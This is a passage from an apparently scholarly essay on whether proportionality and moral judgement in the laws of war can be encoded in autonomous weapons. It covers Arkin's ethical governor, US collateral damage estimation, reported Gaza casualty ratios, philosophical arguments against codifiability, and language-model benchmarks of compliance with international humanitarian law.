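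The treaty's wording does make clear that the comparison uses the harm expected before the attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013), Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College, gives the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but causes fifteen. The attack was still proportionate if five deaths would not have been excessive. But the treaty gives no formula for deciding whether five was too many. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, the ICRC's commentaries treat working out such limits as the armed forces' job.

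### Five levels of necessity, four of damage

Arkin's team filled this gap with a table. Its rows are levels of military necessity, which here means the priority of the target, and its columns are levels of collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians and their property.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
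| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 5 (high) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The team called these values purely hypothetical, and the prototype needed some values to run, but several of them would matter in a real weapon. Rows 3 and 4 are identical, so an officer who moved a target from row 3 to row 4 would change nothing. Row 5 has no upper limit, although the law doesn't exempt important targets from proportionality. Someone would also have to decide how many deaths count as "low", and how to combine different kinds of harm, such as a wrecked school and a broken leg, into one total.

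The team tested the table on a convoy scenario. An unmanned aircraft finds enemy vehicles inside one of its kill zones, with a hospital just to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and an occupied, stationary taxi to the south. The necessity level is 2. The convoy passes the earlier checks, so the governor moves on to proportionality.

The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target, a 500-pound guided bomb. It tries one release position after another and discards any from which the blast would damage the hospital, which is prohibited. For each remaining position it estimates the "carnage", a total of casualties and structural damage, and it keeps the position with the least. Hitting the apartment building would cause more damage than level 2 allows. The program finds a position that spares both buildings, but no position for the bomb removes the danger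 to the taxi. A possible civilian death counts as low damage, which the table allows at level 2, so the governor lets the aircraft drop the bomb.

The law also permits attacks that the attacker expects to kill some civilians, so this isn't a malfunction. But nobody in the simulation considered whether this convoy was worth the lives of the people in this taxi. Whoever wrote "Allowed" in that cell had already accepted low damage for every target at that level.

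If that person had written "Forbidden" instead, the governor would have rejected the bomb, even with the convoy and the taxi in the same positions. Lowering the necessity from 2 to 1 would have had the same effect. The program would then have tried the aircraft's missiles. In the team's invented figures, a missile endangers civilians within 20 feet and the bomb endangers them within 2,000, so the missiles might well have left the taxi unharmed. If they couldn't, the aircraft would not have attacked.

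In the original run the program never evaluated the missiles, because it stops at the first weapon that passes. By the team's figures, the bomb is 90 per cent effective against a small convoy and a missile is 20 per cent effective. If the four missiles on board had independent chances of success, firing all of them would work about 59 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.8^4$). A commander might still choose the bomb. But the duty to take precautions requires attackers to consider weapons that would spare civilians, and the program doesn't compare missiles that have a 59 per cent chance of success and no expected harm to civilians with a bomb that has a 90 per cent chance but may kill a civilian.

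If every release position would damage the apartment building, and the program rates that damage as high, the governor blocks the attack at necessity levels 1 to 4 and allows it at level 5. The choice of level is open to interpretation. Arkin's team describe the necessity in this mission area as "relatively low" in one place and "moderate" in another, but keep the number at 2 throughout. An officer who took "moderate" to mean 3 would have accepted medium damage as well. The people who fill in the table and pick the row make the moral decision, and the program only looks up the result.

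### Estimating casualties in practice

Armed forces have used numbers like these in real wars. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American procedure. Before a strike, an analyst confirms that the target has been identified, looks for civilians and protected objects within range of the weapon's effects, and checks whether another weapon or method would spare them. If none would, the analyst estimates how many civilians the strike would kill or injure. The last step is to determine whether that harm would be excessive and whether a more senior commander must decide.

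The analysis has up to five levels. At the first, the analyst draws a hazard area wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory. If it contains no civilian building or other protected object, and the target raises no special concern such as toxic chemicals, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the analyst shrinks the area by specifying the weapon, the fuse and the construction of nearby buildings. Even a "low" estimate depends on a chosen threshold, which for the first three levels is a risk of up to 10 per cent, accepted by the Joint Chiefs, that a person standing unprotected in the open will be seriously wounded.

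If civilians are still at risk after four levels, the analyst works out a casualty estimate for each building:

$$\text{casualties} = \text{floor area} \times \text{fraction affected} \times \text{people per unit of area} \times \text{casualty factor}$$

The casualty factor is the share of those people likely to be killed or hurt, and it has two possible values. For a guided bomb that explodes underground or inside its target, the factor is 1.0 if a neighbouring building reaches into the inner half of the danger radius and 0.25 if it reaches only the outer half. For an invented house with 3,000 square feet of floor, half of it affected, and six people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is $3 \times 0.5 \times 6 = 9$ casualties with the higher factor and 2.25 with the lower one. Moving the aim point a few feet could cut the estimate from nine to about two, though the real danger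 to the people inside would change much less.

The Joint Chiefs warn that the method is not "an exact science" and that estimates are "perishable". The method leaves out secondary explosions, as well as cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict, such as a taxi that pulls up beside a convoy. In March 2017, according to Defense Daily, an American bomb aimed at two snipers in a building in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike didn't know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved it if he had known. The Joint Chiefs add in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets, which a casualty formula can't detect.

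### The casualty cut-off value

Until 2018 American commanders compared the estimate with a non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value, or NCV. *Lancelot in the Sky* (Adams, 2017) defines it as the maximum number of possible civilian and non-combatant casualties per strike within a decision-maker's authority. If the estimate exceeded the cut-off, the command had to send the target to the defence secretary or the president for review, unless they had delegated the decision.

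The number therefore determined who had to approve a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. With a cut-off of ten, killing eight people to destroy a disused lookout post would still be excessive, and a strike expected to kill twelve might be lawful if the target were important enough. Schmitt likewise calls the whole estimation method a policy instrument for assigning decisions to levels of command. The commander still has to assess the military advantage. The cut-off counts only people, but the treaty also covers damage to homes and other civilian objects.

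Someone also has to define who is counted. The Joint Chiefs' glossary includes wounded soldiers among non-combatants. Adams argues that they do not belong in that category and that the law does not protect them from incidental harm. If six wounded fighters were lying near a target, the two definitions could produce estimates that differ by six.

A 2021 Defense Daily article puts the limit at 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and at zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) explains that a limit of zero describes a target that forces can hit with no chance of killing civilians. Peter Gersten, a senior American officer in the air campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the limit for Osama bin Laden would have been 30 and that for a low-level commander it was typically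 zero. The target's rank thus served roughly the same purpose as the rows in Arkin's table.

Gersten also said that when he expected to need a value of 15, which was above the cut-off, he telephoned General Lloyd Austin, sometimes in the middle of the night, and Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. If his memory is accurate, Gersten had to ask permission to exceed the cut-off but was never refused.

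He traces the idea to the first day of the war in Afghanistan, in October 2001, when a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar with four people around him. Gersten said they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer replied that he couldn't prove it and stopped the strike. Some months later, by Gersten's account, a conference at US Central Command worked on preset limits, so that a commander with a limit of six could strike a target with four people nearby. The dispute had been about who those four people were. A limit of six makes that question irrelevant without answering it, because the commander could strike even if all four were civilians.

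A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that the department dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018 because it was not "effective or useful". Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought it had at least forced a discussion of acceptable harm before a campaign began. Chris Woods, who ran Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, said that civilians fared better when the number was low. Marc Garlasco, who had worked on targeting for Iraq in 2003, thought the number served little purpose, because planners relied on old census figures and nobody checked predicted deaths against actual ones. These views are compatible, since a low cut-off could make commanders more careful even if their estimates of civilian deaths were poor.

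Garlasco said that civilian harm mitigation, a wider programme of planning, tracking and investigation, had replaced the cut-off. In March 2025, *The Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake* (Finkelstein, 2025) reported that the department had marked its own civilian harm mitigation programme for elimination.

### The ratios reported from Gaza

In April 2024 the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Israeli targeting in Gaza, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. It reported that a computer system, Lavender, marked people as suspected Hamas operatives. Officers then authorised the attacks, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, but two of the investigation's sources described the sort of number that such a weapon would need. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed attacks to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative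 Lavender marked. Previously, they said, the army had authorised no collateral damage in attacks on junior operatives.

Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to the outlets, according to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024). By their account, the army set the ratio and the software picked out the people to whom the army applied it, so the headline is wrong to attribute the permission to AI. Fortune (2024) adds from the investigation that some systems' estimates of how many other people were in a building were often wrong, and that the military routinely used unguided bombs because the targets were low-value.

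The Israeli military disputes much of this. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes its statement to the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Fortune quotes the military as saying that it does not carry out strikes when the expected harm is "excessive in relation to the military advantage", which restates the legal test without giving a number. The reported ratio rests on two anonymous sources and doesn't depend on whether Lavender counts as AI.

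If they are right, the number of civilian deaths one army accepted for killing a low-ranking fighter rose from zero to 15 or more under the same legal rule. The American figure for a low-level commander was also typically zero, but it was a cut-off that an officer could ask to exceed, whereas the Israeli ratio was reportedly permission to kill that many civilians.

A flat ratio also treats all junior operatives alike, whether a man is preparing an attack or has stopped fighting for the week, even though the legal test depends on the advantage of the particular attack. And a limit per target doesn't cap total civilian deaths. At 15 civilians per operative, attacks on 1,000 operatives could kill 15,000 civilians without any one attack exceeding the limit.

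### Two values without a common unit

A more basic objection is that nobody can measure military advantage and civilian life on one scale. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. Diakonia's *The principle of proportionality* describes the rule as a balance between two factors "with little relevance to each other". In a 2012 report that Schmitt quotes, Human Rights Watch applied this objection to autonomous weapons, arguing that proportionality takes "more than a balancing of quantitative data" and that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the human psychology involved.

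The objection is right that nobody can calculate the answer, but people can still write one down, because a table like Arkin's doesn't need a common unit for necessity and damage. Its author only has to rank the levels of each and decide which combinations are acceptable.

Consistency narrows the choice a good deal. The table has 20 cells, so there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, ways of filling it in. Suppose that an attack with no collateral damage always passes, that more damage never makes a forbidden attack permissible, and that higher necessity never makes a permissible attack forbidden. Each row then comes down to the highest level of damage it allows, and that level can't fall as necessity rises. The number of tables left is

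$$\binom{8}{5} = 56$$

Arkin's table is one of the 56. A reasonable commander would reject some of the others, such as the one that allows high damage for the least important target. Neither logic nor the treaty determines which of the remaining tables to use, and two officers could agree on every fact about the convoy and still want different ones.

Incommensurability doesn't prevent anyone from programming a proportionality rule, but it does undermine any claim that the rule is objective because it contains numbers. In the International Review of the Red Cross in 2012, Wright argued for institutional mechanisms to assess what counts as excessive. That seems sensible, because if the table can't be calculated, it matters a great deal who chooses it and whether they have to give reasons.

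### Cautious limits set in advance

Schmitt accepted that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage in the near future. He replied to Human Rights Watch that a person could make most of the judgement beforehand, by deciding that destroying a tank generally justifies no more than some level of collateral damage, X, and loading that limit into the weapon. He wanted X to be very conservative, and operators to be able to adjust it for the phase of the war and the area. The software could then raise the limit if it found a concentration of tanks, or change it depending on whether a tank was heading towards the front or away from it. Schmitt admitted that choosing X would be very subjective. But the ICRC's commentary already allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment", and the law requires them only to be reasonable.

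This is a good reply to the claim that proportionality can't be programmed at all, but a weaker one to the objection that military advantage changes during an operation. Schmitt's own examples show how much it can change. Destroying a command post early in a war brings more advantage than destroying the same post when the enemy is close to defeat. A tank firing on friendly troops matters more than one far from the front.

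Let $h(t)$ be the most civilian harm that a reasonable commander would accept for destroying a given tank at time $t$. A fixed limit $X$ is safe for a whole mission, from $t_0$ to $t_1$, only if

$$X \leq \min_{t_0 \leq t \leq t_1} h(t)$$

If the enemy might collapse before the mission ends, or the crew might abandon the tank, that minimum is close to zero. A conservative limit would then allow no expected civilian harm. Such a rule is workable, since American forces used a limit of zero for years, but their officers could telephone a general and ask for a higher one. David Deptula, a retired general who helped design the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Defense Daily that the zero policy backfired because it prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

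Letting the software adjust X helps only with changes that somebody foresaw and that its sensors can detect. A camera can show which way a tank is heading, but not that its commander has agreed to surrender at noon. Wrongly raising the limit is also more dangerous than wrongly lowering it, because civilians may die, whereas a limit that is too low may let a lawful target escape. A cautious designer could let the software lower X on its own but require a person to raise it, which is stricter than Schmitt's proposal.

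The law also requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. An operator in contact with the weapon can notice this and cancel the attack. If contact is lost, the weapon can cancel only for reasons that its programmers anticipated. Ordinary long-range missiles have the same problem, but usually only for minutes or hours. Schmitt's reply is therefore fairly convincing for a short mission in a small area with a working radio link, where $h(t)$ has little time to fall. It is much weaker for a weapon that patrols for several days out of contact, because the officer who set X would have judged a tank's value before the battle began.

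## Whether moral judgement fits into rules

A preset limit like Schmitt's fails when circumstances change after an officer has set it. Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper, and that no finite set of rules could reproduce the verdicts of a morally competent person, however much the people writing the rules knew. In the usual terminology, they deny that moral judgement is codifiable.

### The anti-codifiability argument

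Three philosophers, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, built an objection to autonomous weapons on this claim. They complained that most existing objections concerned faults that engineers might one day fix, such as poor target recognition, and they wanted one that no engineering could answer. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher reduces their argument to two premises and a conclusion:

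1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The conclusion counts against autonomous weapons because of just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight. Purves and colleagues take the theory to require that those who fight be moral agents, able to appreciate moral reasons and act on them. A weapon that chooses its own targets does part of a soldier's job, so on their view it would need moral judgement too.

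Purves and colleagues spend little time on premise 1, which they seem to regard as obvious. Programmers give computers step-by-step instructions, so if nobody can turn moral judgement into instructions, no programmer can supply it. They cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who spent decades criticising artificial intelligence research. He attacked the assumption that formal rules could reproduce complex human behaviour, because people also rely on tacit knowledge that they can't put into words. Purves and colleagues don't settle on what moral judgement needs besides rules. They suggest it might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together, and they doubt that a programmed robot could have any of these.

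They rely mainly on other moral philosophers for premise 2. John McDowell, following Aristotle, argued in 1979 that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He wrote that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

Jonathan Dancy went further with moral particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles at all, because a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. In one of his examples, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it, but not if I find out you stole it from the library. Similarly, in war, the fact that an enemy soldier is walking towards your position is a reason to shoot if he is aiming a rifle, but a reason to hold fire if his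 hands are up.

A defender of rules can answer Dancy by writing a longer rule that mentions the rifle and the hands. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued more generally in 2005 that even if a fact's moral importance changes with the context, a principle might still specify how it changes. Particularists must therefore also claim that no finite list of conditions would be complete.

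A set of rules can be finite and still too long for anyone to write. Suppose exactly 40 yes-or-no facts could bear on whether an attack is right. They have $2^{40}$ possible combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and a table with a verdict for each would reproduce the judgement perfectly, but nobody could fill it in. Anyone who denies that moral judgement can be codified must therefore hold either that nobody can list in advance all the facts that will matter, or that any adequate set of rules would be too long for people to write. Both claims are plausible but would be hard to prove. An incomplete list of facts is the worse problem for a programmer, because the software would have no way to represent the missing facts.

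Purves and colleagues accept that they could be mistaken, but say that if they are right, their claims hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". Danaher finds it fairly plausible that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules, but he isn't certain of it. He also doubts that anyone could prove it well enough to persuade everybody to give up these weapons.

Even a sound argument against autonomous weapons might not settle whether to use them. Danaher imagines a soldier with good moral judgement who is slow and misreads situations, and so picks a morally wrong target 20 per cent of the time. A machine with no moral judgement picks a wrong one 5 per cent of the time. Purves and colleagues concede that a difference like this could outweigh their objection, which they offer as a strong reason against autonomous weapons rather than grounds for an absolute ban. They also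 argue separately that a machine can't act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing.

### Open texture in legal terms

Legal rules can fail to settle a case even when nobody disagrees about morality. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that this happens because the general words in a rule have an "open texture", meaning that their application is unsettled in some cases. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the ban covers roller skates or a toy car. A dictionary doesn't help, because whoever made the rule wasn't thinking about toys. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts. They also haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee, such as how much children's play matters compared with quiet, so somebody has to choose when such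 a case comes up.

Adding a number doesn't solve this. "Within 200 metres of a landmark" avoids the vagueness of "near a landmark", but people could still come across something that might or might not be a landmark. The medical transports that the Geneva Conventions protect raise the same problem. A marked ambulance full of patients clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether a drone that delivers blood to the front and films the terrain on the way does. The diplomats who drafted the Conventions in 1949 could hardly have had a view about such a drone.

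Hart thought that rules settle most ordinary cases and leave choices only at the edges. A machine could apply the settled part, but its program also produces an output for edge cases. If the code defines a medical transport as a road vehicle with a red cross on it, it excludes a medical drone before anyone has considered whether the drone deserves protection. Hart warned about this rigidity in human legal systems, where fixing a word's meaning too firmly decides future cases blindly. A designer can avoid it by adding a third output, "unclear", that sends the case to a person. That works only if the machine can recognise that the case is unclear and has the time and the radio link to ask.

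### What following the laws of war takes

In *LAWS and the Law* (2022), Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy at West Point described three further difficulties. He thinks people underestimate how hard it is to get machines to follow the laws of war because people follow rules so easily themselves, though he doesn't claim that machines will never do it.

He calls one difficulty heterogeneity, meaning that the law contains several kinds of rule. Some are so concrete that anyone who understands them knows how to apply them, such as an order to hold fire until six in the morning. Others are abstract and need many narrower rules to carry them out. The duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians, for example, covers everything an army does and names no particular act. Rules also differ in whether they require, forbid or merely permit an action. The law merely permits ruses, such as camouflage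 and decoys, and Arkin's ethical governor did not provide for rules of this kind.

The semantic difficulty comes from ordinary language. Schieman's example is Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I, which requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets, the rule could be very restrictive or restrict almost nothing. He cites research by Igor Grossmann and colleagues, who found that people use "reasonable" mainly with social norms and context in mind. Since norms differ between communities, the rule's meaning may differ too. A translator must also decide whether the drafters meant something different by "all feasible precautions", which the same article requires elsewhere.

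The third difficulty, which Schieman calls global reasoning, is that people rarely apply one law alone. Article 23(b) of the 1907 Hague Regulations forbids killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have long read it as a ban on assassination, and under the US Army's 1956 field manual it also rules out putting a price on an enemy's head. The article doesn't mention money, so a machine that had only the text could offer a reward for a general, dead or alive, without detecting a conflict.

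That example also suggests a remedy. Once lawyers had agreed on an interpretation, the Army wrote it into the manual, and a programmer could copy it from there. Global reasoning is a serious problem for a machine that must interpret the law by itself, but much less so if lawyers have done the interpreting beforehand.

Schieman's other example is harder to handle this way. Under the First Geneva Convention, the red cross and red crescent mark medical personnel and vehicles that nobody may attack. Schieman writes that rules of engagement in counter-insurgency campaigns have often let soldiers attack unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving medical care, because insurgents also used unmarked vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence from the scene of a fight. The convention exists to protect the wounded, while these rules of engagement serve a military need. To rank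 one above the other, a programmer would have to decide how much care for the wounded should count in that campaign.

### The girl with the goats

In a talk on *Army of None*, Paul Scharre (2018) described a case that tests these arguments well. He was with a sniper team of US Army Rangers on an Afghan mountaintop near the Pakistani border in 2004 (the date comes from Peter Burt's 2018 review of the book). They had moved in at night and found at sunrise that they were badly exposed. A girl of about five or six came out from a nearby village with a couple of goats and walked in a long circle around them, watching. The soldiers later realised that the chirping they had heard was her radio and she had been reporting their position. She left, Taliban fighters arrived, and there was a gunfight.

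Afterwards the team discussed what to do if something similar happened. They thought they might seize the person and search for a radio, so they would know how much time they had. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Yet Scharre believes shooting her would have been legal, because the laws of war set no minimum age and whether someone is a lawful target depends on what they do, and she was scouting for the enemy. He thinks it would still have been wrong, and concludes that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war "would have killed this little girl".

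His reading of the law is common but disputed. In 2009 guidance, the ICRC argued that forces should use no more force than they need, even against civilians taking part in hostilities, which would favour capturing a child where possible. Some military lawyers reject this. The conclusion about the machine also goes too far. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, so a machine that held its fire would also comply. It would have shot the girl only if somebody had also instructed it to attack every lawful target it found, as the governor's obligations require.

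So a programmer needs an extra rule to spare her. The table applies three candidate rules to her case and three others. The case of the child carrying ammunition comes from a veteran's account on the website SOFREP. A six-year-old in Iraq who gave the soldiers flowers sometimes carried ammunition to insurgents during firefights. The rules of engagement allowed the soldiers to shoot her, but no one did. The last two cases are invented.

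| Added rule | Girl with a radio | Six-year-old carrying ammunition in a firefight | Sixteen-year-old firing a rifle at a patrol | Fourteen-year-old directing mortar fire onto a clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never attack anyone under 18 | Spared | Spared | Spared | Spared |
| Never attack anyone under 18 unless they pose an immediate threat to life | Unclear | Probably not spared | Not spared | Not spared |
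| Never attack anyone under 18 unless they are about to kill someone with their own hands | Spared | Spared | Not spared | Spared |

The flat ban gets the first two cases right but leaves a patrol undefended against a teenager with a rifle. SOFREP's writer mentions other soldiers who fired on teenagers intent on killing them. An exception for immediate threats would cover the rifle, but its effect depends on how "immediate" is defined. The girl's radio call brought armed men to the mountaintop, and the ammunition might have killed someone within a minute.

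The wording "with their own hands" fits the first three cases, but it also protects the mortar spotter while shells land on the patients. Many people would think that wrong if nothing else could stop the attack. A programmer could add an exception for children who direct fire. But the girl with the goats was also telling fighters where to find people to attack, and she differs from the spotter mainly in how soon and how certainly her report would lead to deaths. The programmer would then need to specify in numbers how soon and how certain the deaths must be for the exception to apply.

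This is the pattern McDowell predicted, in which each repair produces a new case that looks wrong. Four cases are too few to prove that the repairs would never end, and any single case can be patched. Some of the trouble may also be disagreement. Readers who think nobody should ever kill a fourteen-year-old will see no fault in the third rule, and disagreement about a verdict doesn't show that rules can't capture a single person's verdicts.

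An unmanned weapon also has different options from a team of soldiers. It can't search a child for a radio, but it has no life to protect, so it could fly away or be sacrificed. Its owners could therefore accept the flat ban more easily than a patrol could. Troops and civilians who depended on the weapon would suffer the consequences, and an enemy who learned of the ban might send more children. Someone would also have to set the level of certainty required to classify a person on camera as under 18.

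### How much morality a weapon needs

Armies already teach soldiers a written code and punish them for breaking it, but soldiers also bring their own judgement to the rules. This is the answer to a defender of autonomous weapons who asks why written rules are good enough for a recruit but not for a machine. Even Brad Hooker, a philosopher who bases morality on rules, grants in a passage quoted by Purves and colleagues that working out whether a rule applies can take sensitivity, imagination, interpretation and judgement. Scharre gave a military example in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025. He said commanders can give people orders like "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war." The order is deliberately ambiguous because the commander trusts the subordinate to work out what it means in the situation.

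Still, a weapon may not need most of what the recruit brings. A recruit has to deal with prisoners, frightened villagers and bad orders. A torpedo that hunts submarines does one thing. Let $R$ be the set of situations in which a weapon's rules let it attack, and $W$ the set in which attacking would be wrong. Rules that fully captured moral judgement about attacks would allow every attack that isn't wrong, so $R$ would contain everything outside $W$ and nothing inside it. A cautious designer asks only that

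$$R \cap W = \varnothing$$

which allows the weapon to pass up any number of justified attacks. An empty $R$ satisfies this condition perfectly, but it describes a weapon that never fires, so the useful question is how large $R$ can be before it starts to include wrongful attacks.

Rules are fairly well suited to undersea warfare. Scharre pointed out in his 2018 talk that a large metal object underwater is a submarine and not a school or hospital, though it might be one of your own. McDowell could still produce a troubling case, such as a submarine whose crew are trying to surrender after a ceasefire. Such cases would be rare, especially on a short mission in a small area, but they would be common on land among civilians. Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the case for allowing them in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually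 admitted, though he still finds something ethically wrong with them.

Caution of this kind leaves the hardest judgements to people, who decide where the weapon may operate and when to switch it on, so it doesn't show that morality can be codified. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) draws on the philosopher George Lucas for a similar view, that morality and legality belong to the whole system of people and machines, not just the machines. If so, premise 1 may be true but matter little, because a weapon could be one part of a system in which others exercise the judgement.

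### MacIntosh's case for automating the law

Duncan MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that anyone who values the rule of law should want to automate as much of it as possible. In his view, the rule of law is meant to have people live under impartial principles, but the humans who apply those principles are biased, tired and weak-willed. Robots could apply them without those failings. Humans would still design the robots, but they could do so calmly, with colleagues, judges and interest groups checking the work.

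MacIntosh also notes that legal systems already divide up moral work. Legislators write laws, judges interpret them and police enforce them, so nobody has to be good at everything. A machine, too, would need to be competent only at its own task. He imagines a program called "WebGeneral" that would approve or reject a mission based on platoon leaders' answers to questions about its importance and its risks to soldiers and civilians. He expected an automated general to be easier to build than an automated soldier, because recognising objects was harder for computers than applying rules.

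MacIntosh acknowledges that his argument may presuppose a false picture of law, which he calls the rote conception, in which officials literally apply unambiguous rules. The alternative is the deliberation conception, which treats law as a continuing argument about ambiguous rules and where they apply. He thinks machines could cope even if the deliberation conception is right. Book and case law often support several interpretations of a case, and perhaps none of them is uniquely correct. A machine could pick one at random, search past cases for statements that imply the verdict, and present them as its reasons. In his view "good enough is all that law ever is", so he suggests that we might find the result entirely acceptable if we didn't know how the machine had chosen.

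MacIntosh is right that the law leaves room for choice. A commander weighing a radar site against a few civilian homes may have several lawful answers. But choosing among them at random is hard to reconcile with impartiality, which was MacIntosh's reason for automating the law, since two villages in identical circumstances could get opposite verdicts. In his courtroom example, the machine chooses among interpretations put forward by the parties, and the losing party can usually appeal. In a war, the attacker would supply all the interpretations, and the people being bombed could not appeal. Room for choice also doesn't resolve the case of the girl on the mountain. If shooting her was legal, it was among the acceptable answers, and a machine choosing at random would sometimes have done it.

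MacIntosh accepts part of this problem. He writes that understanding law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, and that often no other law specifies when. A machine that could do everything a person does with law would therefore need morality as well. He proposes supplying it another way, by letting a machine learn to copy people's moral reactions, even if nobody can describe the method behind them.

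### Models that learn without stated rules

Machine learning is the most serious challenge to premise 1. Danaher, discussing Purves and colleagues, pointed out that a programmer can have a machine infer principles from many sample cases without writing them down. Today's large language models have also learned from much of what people have written about law and ethics.

This shows that "codifiable" is ambiguous. It could mean that someone can state the principles in words. McDowell then gives good grounds for premise 2, but premise 1 fails if a machine can learn moral judgement from examples. It could also mean that some finite program can reproduce the verdicts. Premise 1 then holds, because a trained model is a finite program, a long list of numbers with fixed arithmetic for combining them. But premise 2 then means that no computer will ever match human moral verdicts, and an argument about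 written codes doesn't establish that. Purves and colleagues need a single meaning that makes both premises true, which is hard to find.

Researchers have started to test whether learned models reach good verdicts about war. *WARBENCH* (2026) ran language models through 136 military scenarios and scored their decisions for compliance with IHL. Claude Opus 4.6, a large model from Anthropic, scored highest, at 92 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a portable device, scored 31 per cent. Across all the models, disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of violations, attacks on protected sites 27 per cent, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 per cent and restricted weapons 11 per cent, with the rest miscellaneous. The small models broke basic rules, while the most advanced ones avoided egregious errors but occasionally misjudged proportionality when a scenario had several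 competing objectives.

If the score is a share of scenarios, 92 per cent still leaves about 11 of the 136 in breach, which would be a terrible record for an officer. But it is far better than we would expect if computers could not apply the law, and Opus 4.6 is no longer the strongest model. The gap between large and small models matters for weapons because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only the model it carries.

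Whether a model refused scenarios was unrelated to how well it complied with the law. No model refused any scenario set in the post-Soviet region, although the violence there was just as severe as elsewhere and the same law applied. Companies may have trained their models to be more wary of some conflicts than others, in which case a refusal is a poor sign of legal or moral judgement.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) shows how hard it is to score the cases that matter most to this argument. Its "red zone" measure counts how often a model strikes purely civilian targets, and any figure above zero indicates a breach of the principle of distinction. Its "grey zone" measure counts strikes on dual-use infrastructure, such as power stations, which can serve both civilians and armed forces. A high grey-zone count means that the model often chose attacks that require careful judgements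 of proportionality, not that it broke the law. A researcher can count these attacks automatically, but somebody has to judge which were justified.

Schieman doubted in 2022 that learned compliance would be enough. He argued that a model trained on examples of lawful conduct would learn something very close to the rule against targeting civilians, but perhaps with exceptions that nobody intended or could see. He also said that such models handled situations like their training data well and unfamiliar ones badly. Language models have weakened part of this objection, because they can state and discuss the rule as well as imitate lawful behaviour, but they may still break it. Scharre likewise told 80,000 Hours that learned systems tend to fail badly outside their training data, just as rule-based ones fail when no rule fits. Earlier in the interview, his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, had brought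 up language models in a discussion of a 1983 false alarm of a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. She suggested that they might handle such a situation better than hard-coded software, because they seem able to consider context and stakes.

Better scores wouldn't refute McDowell, because his claim was about cases that keep turning up after the code is finished, and any finite list of rules can match a finite test if its authors write enough exceptions. Suppose a model made no errors at all on 136 scenarios drawn at random from the situations it would meet. With 95 per cent confidence, its true error rate $p$ would satisfy

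$$(1-p)^{136} \geq 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \leq 2.2\%$$

A system could therefore score perfectly on the test and still get one decision in every 46 wrong, even if no enemy created situations unlike those in the test.

A successful learned model would bypass the thesis, because it would reach good verdicts, much as people do, even if McDowell is right that nobody can write morality down. Purves and colleagues could reply that the model was only conforming to morality, not exercising judgement, but they would then be relying on their argument about acting for the right reasons.

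A learned model is harder to inspect than a written rule. An officer who objects to a written ban on attacking anyone under 18 can find the sentence and argue about it, but would have to test a learned model to find out whether it treats children differently. A designer could combine the two methods by writing the prohibitions down and using a learned model to classify people as "surrendering" or as a "child". People could then inspect the wording of each prohibition, but the model would still determine who fell under it.

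## What combat experience adds to the judgement being encoded

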